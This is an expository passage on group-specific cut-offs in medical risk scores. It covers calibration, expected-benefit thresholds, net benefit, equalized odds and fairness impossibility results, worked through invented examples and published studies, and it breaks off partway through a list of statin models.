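# Group-Specific Decision Thresholds in Medical Screening and the Use of Protected Attributes

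## How a risk score becomes a decision, and where group membership can enter

A group-specific decision threshold is a cut-off on a medical test or risk score that differs between groups of patients, such as women and men. Medicine has many of them. Laboratories use a lower limit for a woman's blood count than for a man's, and for years cardiologists prescribed blood thinners at one score for men and another for women. Scores and limits that depend on race are more disputed, and *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* recounts how American medical societies have been removing race from theirs. Sex and race are protected attributes, which are characteristics on which the law restricts differences in treatment. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) points out that the list of such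 attributes varies between regions, and that some may reflect biological differences with a legitimate bearing on health.

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to have a condition now or to develop it within some period. A threshold, or cut-off, is the value at which the decision changes, for example from "do not treat" to "treat". The method for calculating the score can be simple or complicated. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "algorithm" for everything from a starting age for breast screening to an AI model that reads retinal scans, because any of these can work worse for some patients than for others.

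### Reading a score

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, each person has a risk score of 2%, 10% or 30% for a condition. A more accurate test later establishes who has it.

| Risk score | People | Have the condition | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

This score is well calibrated, meaning that predicted risk agrees with observed risk. Of the 300 people with a score of 10%, 30 have the condition, and predicted and observed risk also match in the other two rows.

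Now suppose that doctors treat everyone with a score of 10% or more. The rule flags 500 people, including 90 of the 100 who have the condition, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 410 of the 900 who do not have the condition, a false positive rate of 46%. Of the 500 people flagged, 90 have the condition, so the positive predictive value is 18%. If the doctors raise the cut-off to 30% for the same patients with the same scores, sensitivity drops to 60%, the false positive rate drops to 16% and the positive predictive value rises to 30%.

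*Cardiovascular risk algorithms in primary care* compares ten risk scores in patients of the DETECT study. For one score for heart and artery disease, raising the cut-off from a 5% to a 10% risk over ten years lowered the sensitivity from 93% to 78% and the false positive rate from 52% to 31%, and raised the positive predictive value from 14% to 18%.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. If only 10 of the 1,000 invented people had it, a rule with the same 90% sensitivity and 46% false positive rate would have a positive predictive value of about 2%. The chance that a patient with a positive result has the condition can therefore differ greatly between two groups, even when the rule has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both.

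Good calibration across a whole population can hide bad calibration within it. Say that the 300 people with a score of 10% are 150 women, of whom 9 have the condition, and 150 men, of whom 21 do. The row still comes to 10%, but the women's real risk is 6% and the men's is 14%. A worked example in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) has 50 men and 50 women and a score that is calibrated for the hundred together. Within each sex, decisions made with that score do more harm than a blanket policy of treating everyone or treating no one would. The stricter requirement is calibration by group, which Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, write as

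P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for every r and g,

where Y = 1 means that the person has the outcome, R is the score and G is the group. Among women with a score of 10%, in other words, 10% should have the condition, and likewise among men. Even that is not enough to make a score useful. A score of 10% for each of the 1,000 people would be perfectly calibrated overall and would tell a doctor nothing about whom to treat, so a score must also separate people with the condition from people without it.

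### Estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it

Petersen and colleagues stress that estimating a risk is a statistical task, whereas acting on it depends on how bad one thinks the different mistakes are. Data can show that a patient's risk is 10%, but whether that is enough to justify a drug depends on the drug's benefits and harms.

The standard way to set a treatment threshold is to find the point of indifference, the risk at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. Patients above this risk can expect to gain from treatment, and those below it can expect to lose. Foryciarz, Pfohl and colleagues give the example of statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*. The 2019 American guidelines recommend that doctors consider statins once a patient's ten-year risk of heart attack, stroke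 and related disease passes 7.5%. This threshold is based on randomised trials and marks a level of risk where the expected benefit of lower cholesterol exceeds the expected harm of side effects.

Treatment thresholds also depend on judgement and money. *Comparison of Patients Classified as High-Risk* finds that the guidelines of Australia, England and the United States disagree substantially about which patients need preventive treatment, and that neither the evidence nor differences between the populations can explain the gap. Policy makers may also set a threshold to fit their resources. Different thresholds for two groups may therefore reflect real differences in the benefits and harms of treatment, or only a choice by whoever set them.

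### Four places where a protected attribute can enter

1. The normal range against which a clinician reads a test. WHO's *Guideline on haemoglobin cutoffs to define anaemia in individuals and populations* (2024), from the World Health Organization, defines anaemia as less than 130 grams of haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in blood) per litre in men, and less than 120 in women who are not pregnant.
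2. An input to the risk model. The first calculator of a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean included her race and ethnicity, and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances than White women, as Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, describe.
3. The cut-off applied to the finished risk. For patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, doctors used a points score called CHA₂DS₂-VASc and recommended blood thinners from 2 points in men and from 3 in women, according to Yoshimura, Providencia and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme*.
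4. An eligibility or priority rule. Breast-screening programmes invite women from a set age, such as 40, and do not invite men.

Setting a normal range involves a decision as well as a description of healthy people. WHO set its anaemia limits at the 5th percentile of healthy people, so 5% of healthy people fall below them and get a false diagnosis. Its experts considered the 2.5th percentile but preferred the 5th because the higher limit catches more people with an underlying illness. For men, the data supported a haemoglobin limit of about 135 g/L. The experts kept 130, partly because the evidence was limited and partly because they worried about giving iron to men who did not need it.

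### Why an adjusted score and a moved cut-off can be the same thing

The normal range, the model input and the cut-off look like separate design choices, yet a designer can often turn one into another without changing any patient's treatment. Let s be a patient's score and t the cut-off for everybody. For one group, the designer multiplies the score by a positive number k. Members of that group then receive treatment if

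k × s ≥ t, which is the same condition as s ≥ t/k.

If a group's scores are multiplied by k = 1.25 and the treatment threshold t is 10%, people in that group receive treatment from an unadjusted score of 8%, and everybody else from 10%. The rule therefore has two thresholds in practice, although it is written with one. The same algebra applies to tests where low values indicate a problem, such as the kidney-function estimates that for years included a multiplier for patients recorded as Black.

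Subtracting a correction from a patient's result likewise leads to the same decision as adding it to the cut-off. Haemoglobin rises in people who live at altitude, so WHO publishes a correction and allows clinicians to apply it either way. At 2,000 to 2,499 metres the correction is 14 grams per litre. A woman who lives at 2,200 metres and has a result of 130 is anaemic under both methods, because her corrected result of 116 is below the usual cut-off of 120 and her raw result is below the corrected cut-off of 134.

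The stroke score CHA₂DS₂-VASc had two adjustments for sex that cancelled out. It gave women one extra point, but the treatment threshold was also one point higher for women. A woman with two points from other risk factors scored 3 and needed 3, while a man with the same two points scored 2 and needed 2. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology dropped sex from the score and recommended treatment from 2 points for everyone, which did not change who qualified. Yoshimura and colleagues tested the new score on British records of 126,428 patients who were not taking blood thinners. It distinguished patients who later had a stroke or other clot from those who did not about as well as the old score. Women in the high-risk category had more of these events than men in that category, but they already qualified for treatment.

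The equivalence is exact when the adjustment depends on the group alone. Where a model has a separate equation for each sex, as the European heart-risk score SCORE2 does, the matching cut-off may shift with age, blood pressure and other predictors, in which case no single t/k will reproduce the adjustment. The equivalence also covers only one decision at a time. Doctors use estimated kidney function to diagnose disease, choose drugs and refer patients for transplant, so changing the estimate shifts the effective cut-off for all three, while changing one cut-off leaves the others alone. Adjusting the score also changes the risk a patient is told, even if the treatment is the same.

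Priority rules are harder to describe as a change in cut-off. When intensive-care beds or donor kidneys are scarce, a patient's place in the queue depends on the other patients, so an adjustment that moves one group up moves another down.

A system can have group-specific thresholds that nobody designed. In an illustration by Foryciarz and colleagues, doctors treat at a score of 7.5%, but the score is miscalibrated, so people with that score have a real risk of 10% in one group and 6% in another. Foryciarz and colleagues call these real risks the implied thresholds. The second group gets treatment at a lower real risk than the first, although the same score cutoff applies to both. Leaving sex or race out of a model can cause this if the attribute carries information that the other inputs miss.

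*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 models that detect findings such as pneumonia on chest X-rays, at two hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no model differed significantly between race groups in how well it ranked images, meaning how often an image with the finding scored above one without it. But at a single shared cut-off, the false positive rate differed between groups in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with a median gap of 12 false alarms per 100 clear X-rays at the first and 6 at the second. The group with the lowest false positive rate also tended to have the lowest sensitivity, as one would expect if the models' scores were generally lower for that group. The gaps show that one cut-off can work quite differently from group to group, but they do not prove that the scores are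 wrong for anyone, since error rates also diverge when one group contains more people at high risk.

### What the categories record

Sex and race raise different questions. A midwife or doctor usually records sex at birth from anatomy, and for many tests that record matches the relevant biology fairly closely. WHO uses the same anaemia limits for boys and girls up to age 14 and separate limits for men and women from 15, after most of puberty. But the match is imperfect, and according to *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, one reason for dropping sex from the stroke score was that it may not properly account for patients who are non-binary or transgender or who take gender-affirming hormones. The same review also makes a case for keeping it, because women with atrial fibrillation have more strokes than men even after allowing for other risk factors. However, Yoshimura and colleagues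 cite a Finnish cohort in which women's stroke rate was 20 to 30% higher than men's around 2007 but no longer significantly higher by 2018, probably in part because care improved. A sex difference in a risk score may therefore partly reflect how well doctors treated women at the time.

Patients or staff usually enter the race on a medical record, often by choosing from a government list. The entry can vary between admissions, so for one of their two hospitals, Lotfinia and colleagues had to use the race recorded most often for each patient. The categories are also coarse. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (2023) notes that diabetes is nearly twice as common in Indian as in Chinese patients, a difference that is hidden when both are recorded as "Asian". *Bias in medical AI* describes race as an unreliable proxy for genetic differences.

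Race in a risk score can reflect social factors, or an accident of who is in the data. An American heart-failure score that hospitals use to help decide who gets intensive and specialist care lowers the predicted risk of death for Black patients. Coots and colleagues suggest this may be because the Black patients who reached specialist care had better access to doctors, and so were healthier than Black patients in general. The same adjustment might understate the risk of Black patients in a hospital that serves poorer people.

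Guideline writers have treated sex and race differently. WHO sets haemoglobin limits for men and women that are 10 grams per litre apart. It reports a gap of the same size in average haemoglobin between White and Black people but recommends no adjustment for it, citing insufficient evidence, widespread mixed ancestry and the difficulty of putting such a rule into practice. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel also decided against using race to interpret lung tests. Race can still be useful for prediction. When Coots and colleagues fitted a simple diabetes model without race, it underestimated the risk of Asian patients and overestimated that of White patients, whatever the reasons for the difference.

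A designer can often move a protected attribute from the cut-off into the score, or hide its use entirely, so it matters little whether a rule names the attribute in the cut-off or in the score. The main question is whether two patients with the same measurements should ever receive different treatment because one is a woman or is Black, and what evidence about their health would justify it.

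## The argument for one threshold on accurately estimated risk

One view is that patients with the same risk should get the same treatment, whatever their sex or race. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, defend this as a general principle for decisions based on risk scores. They argue that decision makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as the data allow, using protected attributes where these improve the estimate, and then apply one threshold to everybody. Under this rule, two patients with the same blood pressure and cholesterol may still receive different treatment if sex or race shows that one has a higher risk.

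### Where the threshold comes from

Let B be the good that treatment does to a person who has the condition, compared with leaving that person untreated, and let H be the harm that it does to a person who does not have it. For a patient whose risk is p, treatment brings B with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is

p × B − (1 − p) × H,

which is positive when

p > H / (H + B).

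The best threshold is the loss to a non-case from treatment divided by the sum of that loss and the gain to a true case. If a true case gains 9 units and a non-case loses 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among ten patients with a 10% risk, on average one gains 9 units and nine lose 1 unit each, so treating them all has no net benefit.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, use the same formula and point out that the ratio is usually subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. In an expanded 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues apply the formula to diabetes screening. Everyone who takes the blood test bears its cost in money and inconvenience, but only people who turn out to have diabetes benefit from early treatment.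 The threshold is then the cost of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment. If the benefit is 50 times the cost, doctors should screen people whose risk is at least 2%.

Nothing in the formula mentions sex or race. It leads to one threshold for every group under four conditions:

1. The risk estimate is right in every group.
2. Treatment does the same good to a true case, and the same harm to a non-case, in every group.
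3. There is enough treatment for everybody above the threshold.
4. The aim is the largest total of good minus harm, and a unit counts the same whoever receives it.

The total in the last condition must also include everyone the decision affects. Counting only the patients gives nearly the same total for diabetes screening, but not for infectious diseases, because testing or vaccinating one person protects others, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note.

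### Two groups and one threshold

The table gives the expected result of treating everyone in each risk band for two invented groups of 1,000 people in which all four conditions hold. A true case gains 9 units from treatment and a non-case loses 1.

| True risk | Gain per person treated | Group A: people | Group A: cases | Group A: total gain | Group B: people | Group B: cases | Group B: total gain |
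|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +1.0 | 400 | 80 | +400 | 100 | 20 | +100 |
| 8% | −0.2 | 300 | 24 | −60 | 400 | 32 | −80 |
| 2% | −0.8 | 300 | 6 | −240 | 500 | 10 | −400 |
| All | | 1,000 | 110 | +100 | 1,000 | 62 | −380 |

With a 10% threshold, doctors treat only the people at 20% risk. The two groups together gain 500 units, the most that any rule based on these risks can achieve. The positive predictive value is 20% in both groups, so a positive result means the same risk for a patient in either group.

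The rule treats 40% of group A and 10% of group B, and it finds 80 of the 110 cases in group A but only 20 of the 62 in group B. Advocates of equal error rates object to that gap. Suppose doctors try to narrow it by also treating the people in group B at 8% risk. They find 32 more cases, who gain 288 units in total, but they also treat 368 people without the condition, who lose 368 units in total. The net loss is 80 units, all of it in group B. The main strength of the argument is that, where treatment is not scarce, lowering one group's threshold below the best value harms that group's members, on average, by the group's own standard of benefit and harm.

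Real risk distributions show the same pattern. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated diabetes risk from age, body mass index and race in a survey of about 15,000 American adults. At a screening threshold of 1.5%, doctors would test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To test 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans with a fairly high risk would then miss a worthwhile test, and some White Americans would be tested even though their risk is too low to justify it.

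### Net benefit

Doctors can seldom put numbers on B and H separately, but they can often say at what risk they would treat. That threshold t reveals the ratio between the two, because H/B = t/(1 − t). Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, built a method for judging prediction models on this relation. Its central quantity, net benefit, counts the true cases that a rule treats and subtracts the non-cases, weighted by their relative harm:

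net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of treated people who have the condition, FP is the number who do not, and N is the population size. At a 10% threshold the weight is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments offset the benefit of one necessary treatment. In group A, the rule that treats the 20% band has a net benefit of 80/1,000 − (320/1,000)/9, or 0.044. This is as good as treating 44 true cases in every 1,000 people and nobody else. In group B, the same rule has a net benefit of 0.011. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in both groups, and treating everybody has a net benefit of 0.011 in group A and −0.042 in group B.

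Group A's higher net benefit does not mean that the rule favours group A, because net benefit can never exceed the share of people who have the condition and so tends to be higher in sicker groups. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, find standard net benefit unsuitable for comparing groups because a policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, even though it leaves more people ill where the disease is common. They add the share of people without the condition to the score and scale the gain from treatment by how well the treatment works. For a fully effective treatment, group A scores 0.890 and group B 0.938 when nobody is treated. Under the single 10% threshold, they score 0.934 and 0.949, so the gap shrinks by more than two thirds even though the rule takes no account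 of it.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested their measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They predicted each person's five-year risk of type 2 diabetes and assumed that doctors would refer everyone above 15% to a lifestyle programme. With no programme, the White group scored 9,801 out of 10,000 and the Asian group, where diabetes is far more common, scored 9,380. With one threshold applied to a model that included ethnicity, the scores were 9,808 and 9,435. The difference in health narrowed by 48 points, only about a ninth, because a larger share of the Asian group was above the threshold. These results rely on an estimate of the programme's effect from an earlier trial, which the researchers assumed was the same for every ethnic group.

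One threshold also did well in a comparison of ways to train a model. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, predicted the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke to decide who should take statins. They trained some models in the ordinary way and others with a penalty for differences between groups in error rates or other measures of accuracy. The penalties typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training followed by a suitable choice of threshold. Pfohl and colleagues limit the result to cases where the records are equally reliable for every group and no shortage restricts the choice of threshold.

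### When one group gains more from treatment

Now suppose a true case in group B gains 14 units instead of 9, perhaps because the disease progresses faster in that group, and everything else stays the same. The best threshold for group B falls to 1/(1 + 14), or 6.7%, so its 8% band is now above the threshold. Treating that band gives the 32 true cases 448 units in total and harms the 368 others by one unit each, for a net gain of 80 units instead of a net loss of 80.

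With a threshold of 10% for group A and 6.7% for group B, the two groups together gain 680 units. A single threshold of 10% would give 600. A single threshold of 6.7% would give 620, which is less than 680 because doctors would also treat 300 people in group A who lose from treatment on average. A single threshold on risk is therefore no longer the best rule, but doctors should still treat each patient whose expected gain is positive, which was the reasoning behind it.

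That reasoning also limits the case for a group-specific threshold. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that people may gain or lose different amounts from a decision, for example because of their age, and that the best rule then uses each person's own expected gain. A group average can be a poor estimate of that gain. Suppose the average of 14 in group B comes from two halves, one in which a true case gains 9 units and one in which a true case gains 19. Treating everyone in the 8% band still brings 80 units. Treating only the 200 people in the half that gains more brings 120, because treating the other 200 loses 40. If a doctor can tell the halves apart by age or stage of disease, a threshold based on that feature works better than one based on the group. A group threshold is most useful when nobody can measure the cause of the difference.

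Setting a lower threshold for one group requires evidence that treatment helps its true cases more, or harms its non-cases less, than in other groups. A trial showing that a drug prevents more deaths in that group is not enough by itself, since the reason may be only that more people in the group were going to die. A common threshold already accounts for that higher risk by placing more of the group above it, so lowering the threshold as well would count the same difference twice.

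### When the score is wrong for one group

Suppose the values are again 9 and 1, but the score is inaccurate for group B. The 400 people whose score is 8% have a true risk of 12%, so 48 of them have the condition. A 10% cut-off on the score leaves all 400 untreated, although treating them would give the 48 cases a total benefit of 432 units and do one unit of harm to each of the other 352, a net gain of 80. Lowering group B's cut-off on the score to 8% corrects for this error. The written rule now has two cut-offs, but both correspond to a 10% threshold on true risk.

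Pfohl and colleagues give the general method. A designer plots the observed risk at each score and sets the cut-off at the score where observed risk equals the desired threshold. This works as long as observed risk rises steadily with the score.

When Corbett-Davies and colleagues left race out of their diabetes score, a single cut-off of 1.5% amounted to a risk threshold of about 1% for White patients and about 3% for Asian patients. Someone who objects on principle to group-specific cut-offs therefore has to say whether the principle applies to cut-offs on scores or on risks.

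The argument needs more than calibration within each group, because a score that gives everybody in group B the group's average risk, 6.2%, is also calibrated. Everybody then falls below the 10% threshold, so the 100 people at 20% risk go untreated and the group loses its 100 units. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice in which American banks refused loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that scored applicants by postcode alone, ignoring income and credit history, could deny loans to creditworthy Black applicants while using a calibrated score and one threshold. In medicine the cause is more likely to be missing information than malice. For instance, a model may lack the test results that separate high-risk from low-risk patients in one group. Lowering the cut-off cannot fix a score that is the same for everybody in group B. Doctors would still treat all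 1,000 people or none, so the designer has to collect better data.

### When the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for illness

Checking a score means comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes, and those records may be misleading. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and social workers. Obermeyer and colleagues studied it in 2019, and Coots and colleagues describe the findings. The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care over the following year, on the reasoning that the sickest patients cost the most. Its scores were well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

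Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score, the cut-off for a place in the programme, had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, so a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate Black patients' illness. The programme therefore gave places to healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients, even though it used one cut-off and its score passed the usual test of calibration.

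Suppose that spending rises in proportion to illness but that one group receives 20% less care for the same illness. Its members must then be 25% sicker than other patients to reach the same predicted cost. The designer could lower that group's cut-off by 20%, but would need a measure of illness to know that 20% is the right amount, and with that measure it would be simpler to predict illness directly. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that predicting an index that combined health with cost, instead of cost alone, would direct more of the help to Black patients.

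The same problem can affect an outcome that looks purely medical. Coots and colleagues trained their diabetes models on survey data that combined a blood test with a question about whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the disease. They say that with the question alone, the models would have predicted diagnoses and might have underestimated diabetes in groups that see doctors less often. To detect this kind of error, a designer needs an independent measurement, such as a blood test given to everyone in a sample, because checking the model against the same records would not reveal it.

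### When there is not enough treatment

The care-management programme had limited places, so some patients who would have gained from it missed out. If the aim is still the largest total benefit, the rule-maker ranks patients by expected gain and fills the places in that order. When benefits and harms are the same for everyone, this amounts to a single risk threshold above H/(H + B).

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this for judges deciding which defendants to detain before trial. If every detention has the same cost, the rule that prevents the most crime for that cost is a single risk threshold for all races. A limit on the number of people detained also leads to a single threshold, because it acts like a higher cost per person. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah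 and Vickers adapt net benefit to limited capacity by counting only the benefit a model can deliver with the resources available.

Ranking by expected gain does not always settle who goes first. Suppose there are 250 places for the 500 people at 20% risk in the two invented groups. Each person treated gains 1 unit on average, so the total gain is 250 whoever gets the places. A lottery would give about 200 places to group A and 50 to group B. Treating all 100 high-risk people in group B first, and then 150 from group A, would produce the same total. A rule-maker can therefore favour a group among patients with equal expected gains without reducing the total, although the patients who lose their place in the queue are worse off.

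### Giving extra weight to the worse-off

Some people think a unit of benefit counts for more when it goes to certain people, such as those who are sicker, poorer or have had worse care. Suppose a rule-maker multiplies every gain and loss in one group by a weight w greater than 1. If treatment is plentiful, the best threshold for that group is still H/(H + B), because the weight multiplies both the harm of unnecessary treatment and the benefit of necessary treatment, and so cancels out. Caring more about a group also strengthens the reason not to treat its members when they can expect to lose from treatment.

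Scarcity changes this. Let c be the expected gain that a patient must offer to win a place when all patients have equal weight. A patient with weight w gets a place if w × (p × B − (1 − p) × H) is greater than c, which is the same as

p > (H + c/w) / (H + B).

With the values of 9 and 1 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 15% for patients of ordinary weight and 12.5% for patients whose gains count double. As places become plentiful, c falls to zero and both thresholds return to 10%.

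The expected gain lost to this preference depends on who is competing for the place. In the variant where group B's middle band really has a risk of 12%, suppose there are just enough places for the 500 people at 20%. Moving one place from a person at 20% risk in group A to a person at 12% in group B reduces the expected gain from 1 unit to 0.2. A rule-maker would make this move only if they valued a unit of gain in group B more than five times as much as a unit in group A.

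In practice the competing patients may be much closer together. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung-cancer screening for about 480,000 people in UK Biobank, using a threshold of 1.5% risk over six years and assuming that only 3% of people could have a scan. They compared policies ranging from the one with the largest total benefit to the one that did most for the most deprived fifth of the population. Across that range the overall score fell by 0.8 points per 10,000 people, while the score of the most deprived fifth rose by 4.2. With scans for only 1% of people, the differences were 0.7 and 2.8. Favouring the most deprived fifth therefore lowered the overall score only slightly, although all these effects are small, and the model assumed that a scan does equal good in rich and poor areas. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues add that more scanners would remove the conflict, because with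 enough places the best policy for each group is also the best for the whole population.

A protected attribute is also only a rough guide to which individuals are worse off. A rule that gives extra weight to everyone in group B will favour its healthy and wealthy members over sick and poor people in group A. Deprivation, which Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used, or the severity of a patient's illness would often be closer to what the rule-maker cares about.

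Coots and colleagues accept that policy makers may want to give one group priority for a scarce treatment, even if that somewhat reduces total benefit, but want them to make that choice openly rather than adjust the risk estimate so that the group looks sicker. The adjustment would also affect decisions where nothing is scarce, leading doctors to treat people who do not need it.

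## The argument for equal error rates

In the two invented groups, the single 10% threshold gives an ill person a 73% chance of treatment in group A and a 32% chance in group B. Some researchers consider that gap unfair in itself, because they think doctors should be equally likely to find people who are equally ill, whatever their group. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, researchers most often define fairness in clinical prediction this way, requiring equal sensitivity across protected groups, or both equal sensitivity and an equal false positive rate.

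### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave both versions their standard definitions. The stricter one, equalized odds, requires that

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for y = 1 and for y = 0,

where D = 1 means that doctors treat the person, Y = 1 means that the person has the condition, and G is the group. With y = 1 the equation demands equal sensitivity, and with y = 0 it demands equal false positive rates. Equal opportunity keeps only the demand for equal sensitivity. A perfect test would satisfy both, because doctors would treat every ill person and nobody else.

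With an imperfect test, a single threshold seldom gives two groups the same sensitivity, or the same sensitivity and false positive rate. For each group, a designer can plot sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the same threshold usually falls at different points on the two curves. The designer can match sensitivity alone by choosing a separate threshold for each group. Matching both rates requires a point that both groups can reach. Hardt and colleagues show that this may require randomly giving people with scores between two cut-offs a favourable decision with some fixed probability.

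To match group A's sensitivity of 73%, doctors must find 45 of the 62 cases in group B. They already find 20 at the 20% risk level, so they need 25 of the 32 cases at the 8% level. They cannot tell which of the 400 people at that level are ill, so they have to treat about 78% of them, or 314 people, chosen at random because all have the same score. (With a more finely graded score, doctors could use a lower cut-off for group B instead.) These 314 people lose an average of 0.2 units each, or about 63 in total.

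| Rule | Sensitivity, A | Sensitivity, B | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Total gain, A | Total gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 10% threshold | 73% | 32% | 36% | 8.5% | +400 | +100 |
| Equal sensitivity | 73% | 73% | 36% | 39% | +400 | +37 |
| Equalized odds | 78% | 78% | 43% | 43% | +386 | +29 |

The last row shows the best rule that equalizes both error rates. Doctors treat everyone at 20% risk, and at 8% risk they treat 69 of the 300 people in group A and 353 of the 400 in group B. Both groups do worse under this rule than under the single threshold.

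### Who should bear the uncertainty

Hardt and colleagues accept that their criteria cause losses, but want the decision maker to bear them. When a score predicts badly for a small group, its members usually suffer, because the score doesn't identify the reliable borrowers or the ill patients among them. Equal opportunity shifts the losses from poor predictions to the decision maker, who then has a reason to improve them. In their lending example, based on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, a lender using one threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, compared with 92.8% under equal opportunity and 80.2% under equalized odds.

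This argument fits medicine only in part. If the treatment is a harmless scan paid for by a health service, the service does bear the cost of extra false positives. If it is a drug with side effects, the 314 extra people in group B bear the harm, although the rule was meant to help their group.

Recent clinical work defends the criterion with ideas from the philosopher John Rawls. His principle of fair equality of opportunity holds that people's chances in life should not depend on their background. *Can health justice be measured?* describes how Norman Daniels extended this principle to health, arguing that disease and unequal access to care restrict what people can do with their lives. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to risk scores in *Towards Fair Predictions* and conclude that patients with similar medical need should have similar chances of being correctly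 prioritised. They also argue that Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, favours finding the patients in greatest need.

Wang and colleagues think the argument matters most when patients compete for care, as on a waiting list, and less when everyone eligible can have a cheap preventive service. They therefore test how well a model ranks people from different groups against each other. Using data from three American heart studies, they compared pairs of one Black and one White person in which one had a stroke before the other. A standard model gave the higher risk to the person with the earlier stroke in 83% of pairs when that person was Black, but in only 62% when that person was White. If clinics used this ranking to ration prevention, White people who were going to have a stroke would tend to miss out.

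The difference principle gives weaker support for equal error rates than it seems to. Suppose group B is less advantaged. It gains 100 units under the single threshold and 37 under equal sensitivity, so a Rawlsian who counts health benefits would choose the single threshold.

Fair equality of opportunity is a better basis, but the argument then depends on what "similar need" means. Equal sensitivity is measured among people who turn out to be ill, while doctors have to act before they know who is ill. If two patients both have an 8% risk, equal sensitivity gives the patient in group B a 78% chance of treatment and the patient in group A none. Giving ill people in both groups the same chance of treatment therefore requires giving people with the same risk different chances, and the two sides disagree about which kind of equality matters.

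### Why no score can satisfy both sides

Let p be the prevalence, the share of a group that has the condition. Among N people, a rule with a given sensitivity flags sensitivity × p × N true cases. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms for each of them. Dividing the false alarms by the (1 − p) × N people without the condition gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity.

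In both invented groups the single threshold has a PPV of 20%, which means four false alarms per true case. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.124 × 4 × 0.73, or 36%, for group A and 0.066 × 4 × 0.32, or 8.5%, for group B. If a better score raised the sensitivity in group B to 73% and kept the PPV at 20%, the false positive rate there would be 19%, still about half of group A's. When prevalence differs, a rule cannot have the same PPV, sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups unless it produces no false alarms or finds no cases.

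Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, an American score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be labelled high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both races. Of the 6,150 defendants Chouldechova examined, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants reoffended. Because these prevalences were so far apart, both sides' figures could be correct.

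Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on any threshold. They ask for calibration by group, for the same average score among ill people in each group, and for the same average score among healthy people in each group. Let x be the average score of the ill and y that of the healthy. In a calibrated group the average score of all members equals the prevalence, so

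p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, and therefore p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x).

If two groups share x and y, they must also have the same prevalence, unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). In the invented example, ill people have an average score of 16.4% in group A and 10.9% in group B, although the scores are exactly right for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or prevalence is nearly equal. They add that the conflict is the same whether an algorithm or a human makes the estimate.

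### A test on statin decisions

Foryciarz and colleagues measured what equalized odds would do to decisions about statins. They pooled six American heart studies, with 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no history of heart attack or stroke and were not taking statins, and built three versions of a score for ten-year risk:

- an ordinary model that included sex and race;
- the same model with its predictions corrected separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men;
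- a model trained with a penalty for differences between those four groups in false positive and missed-case rates.

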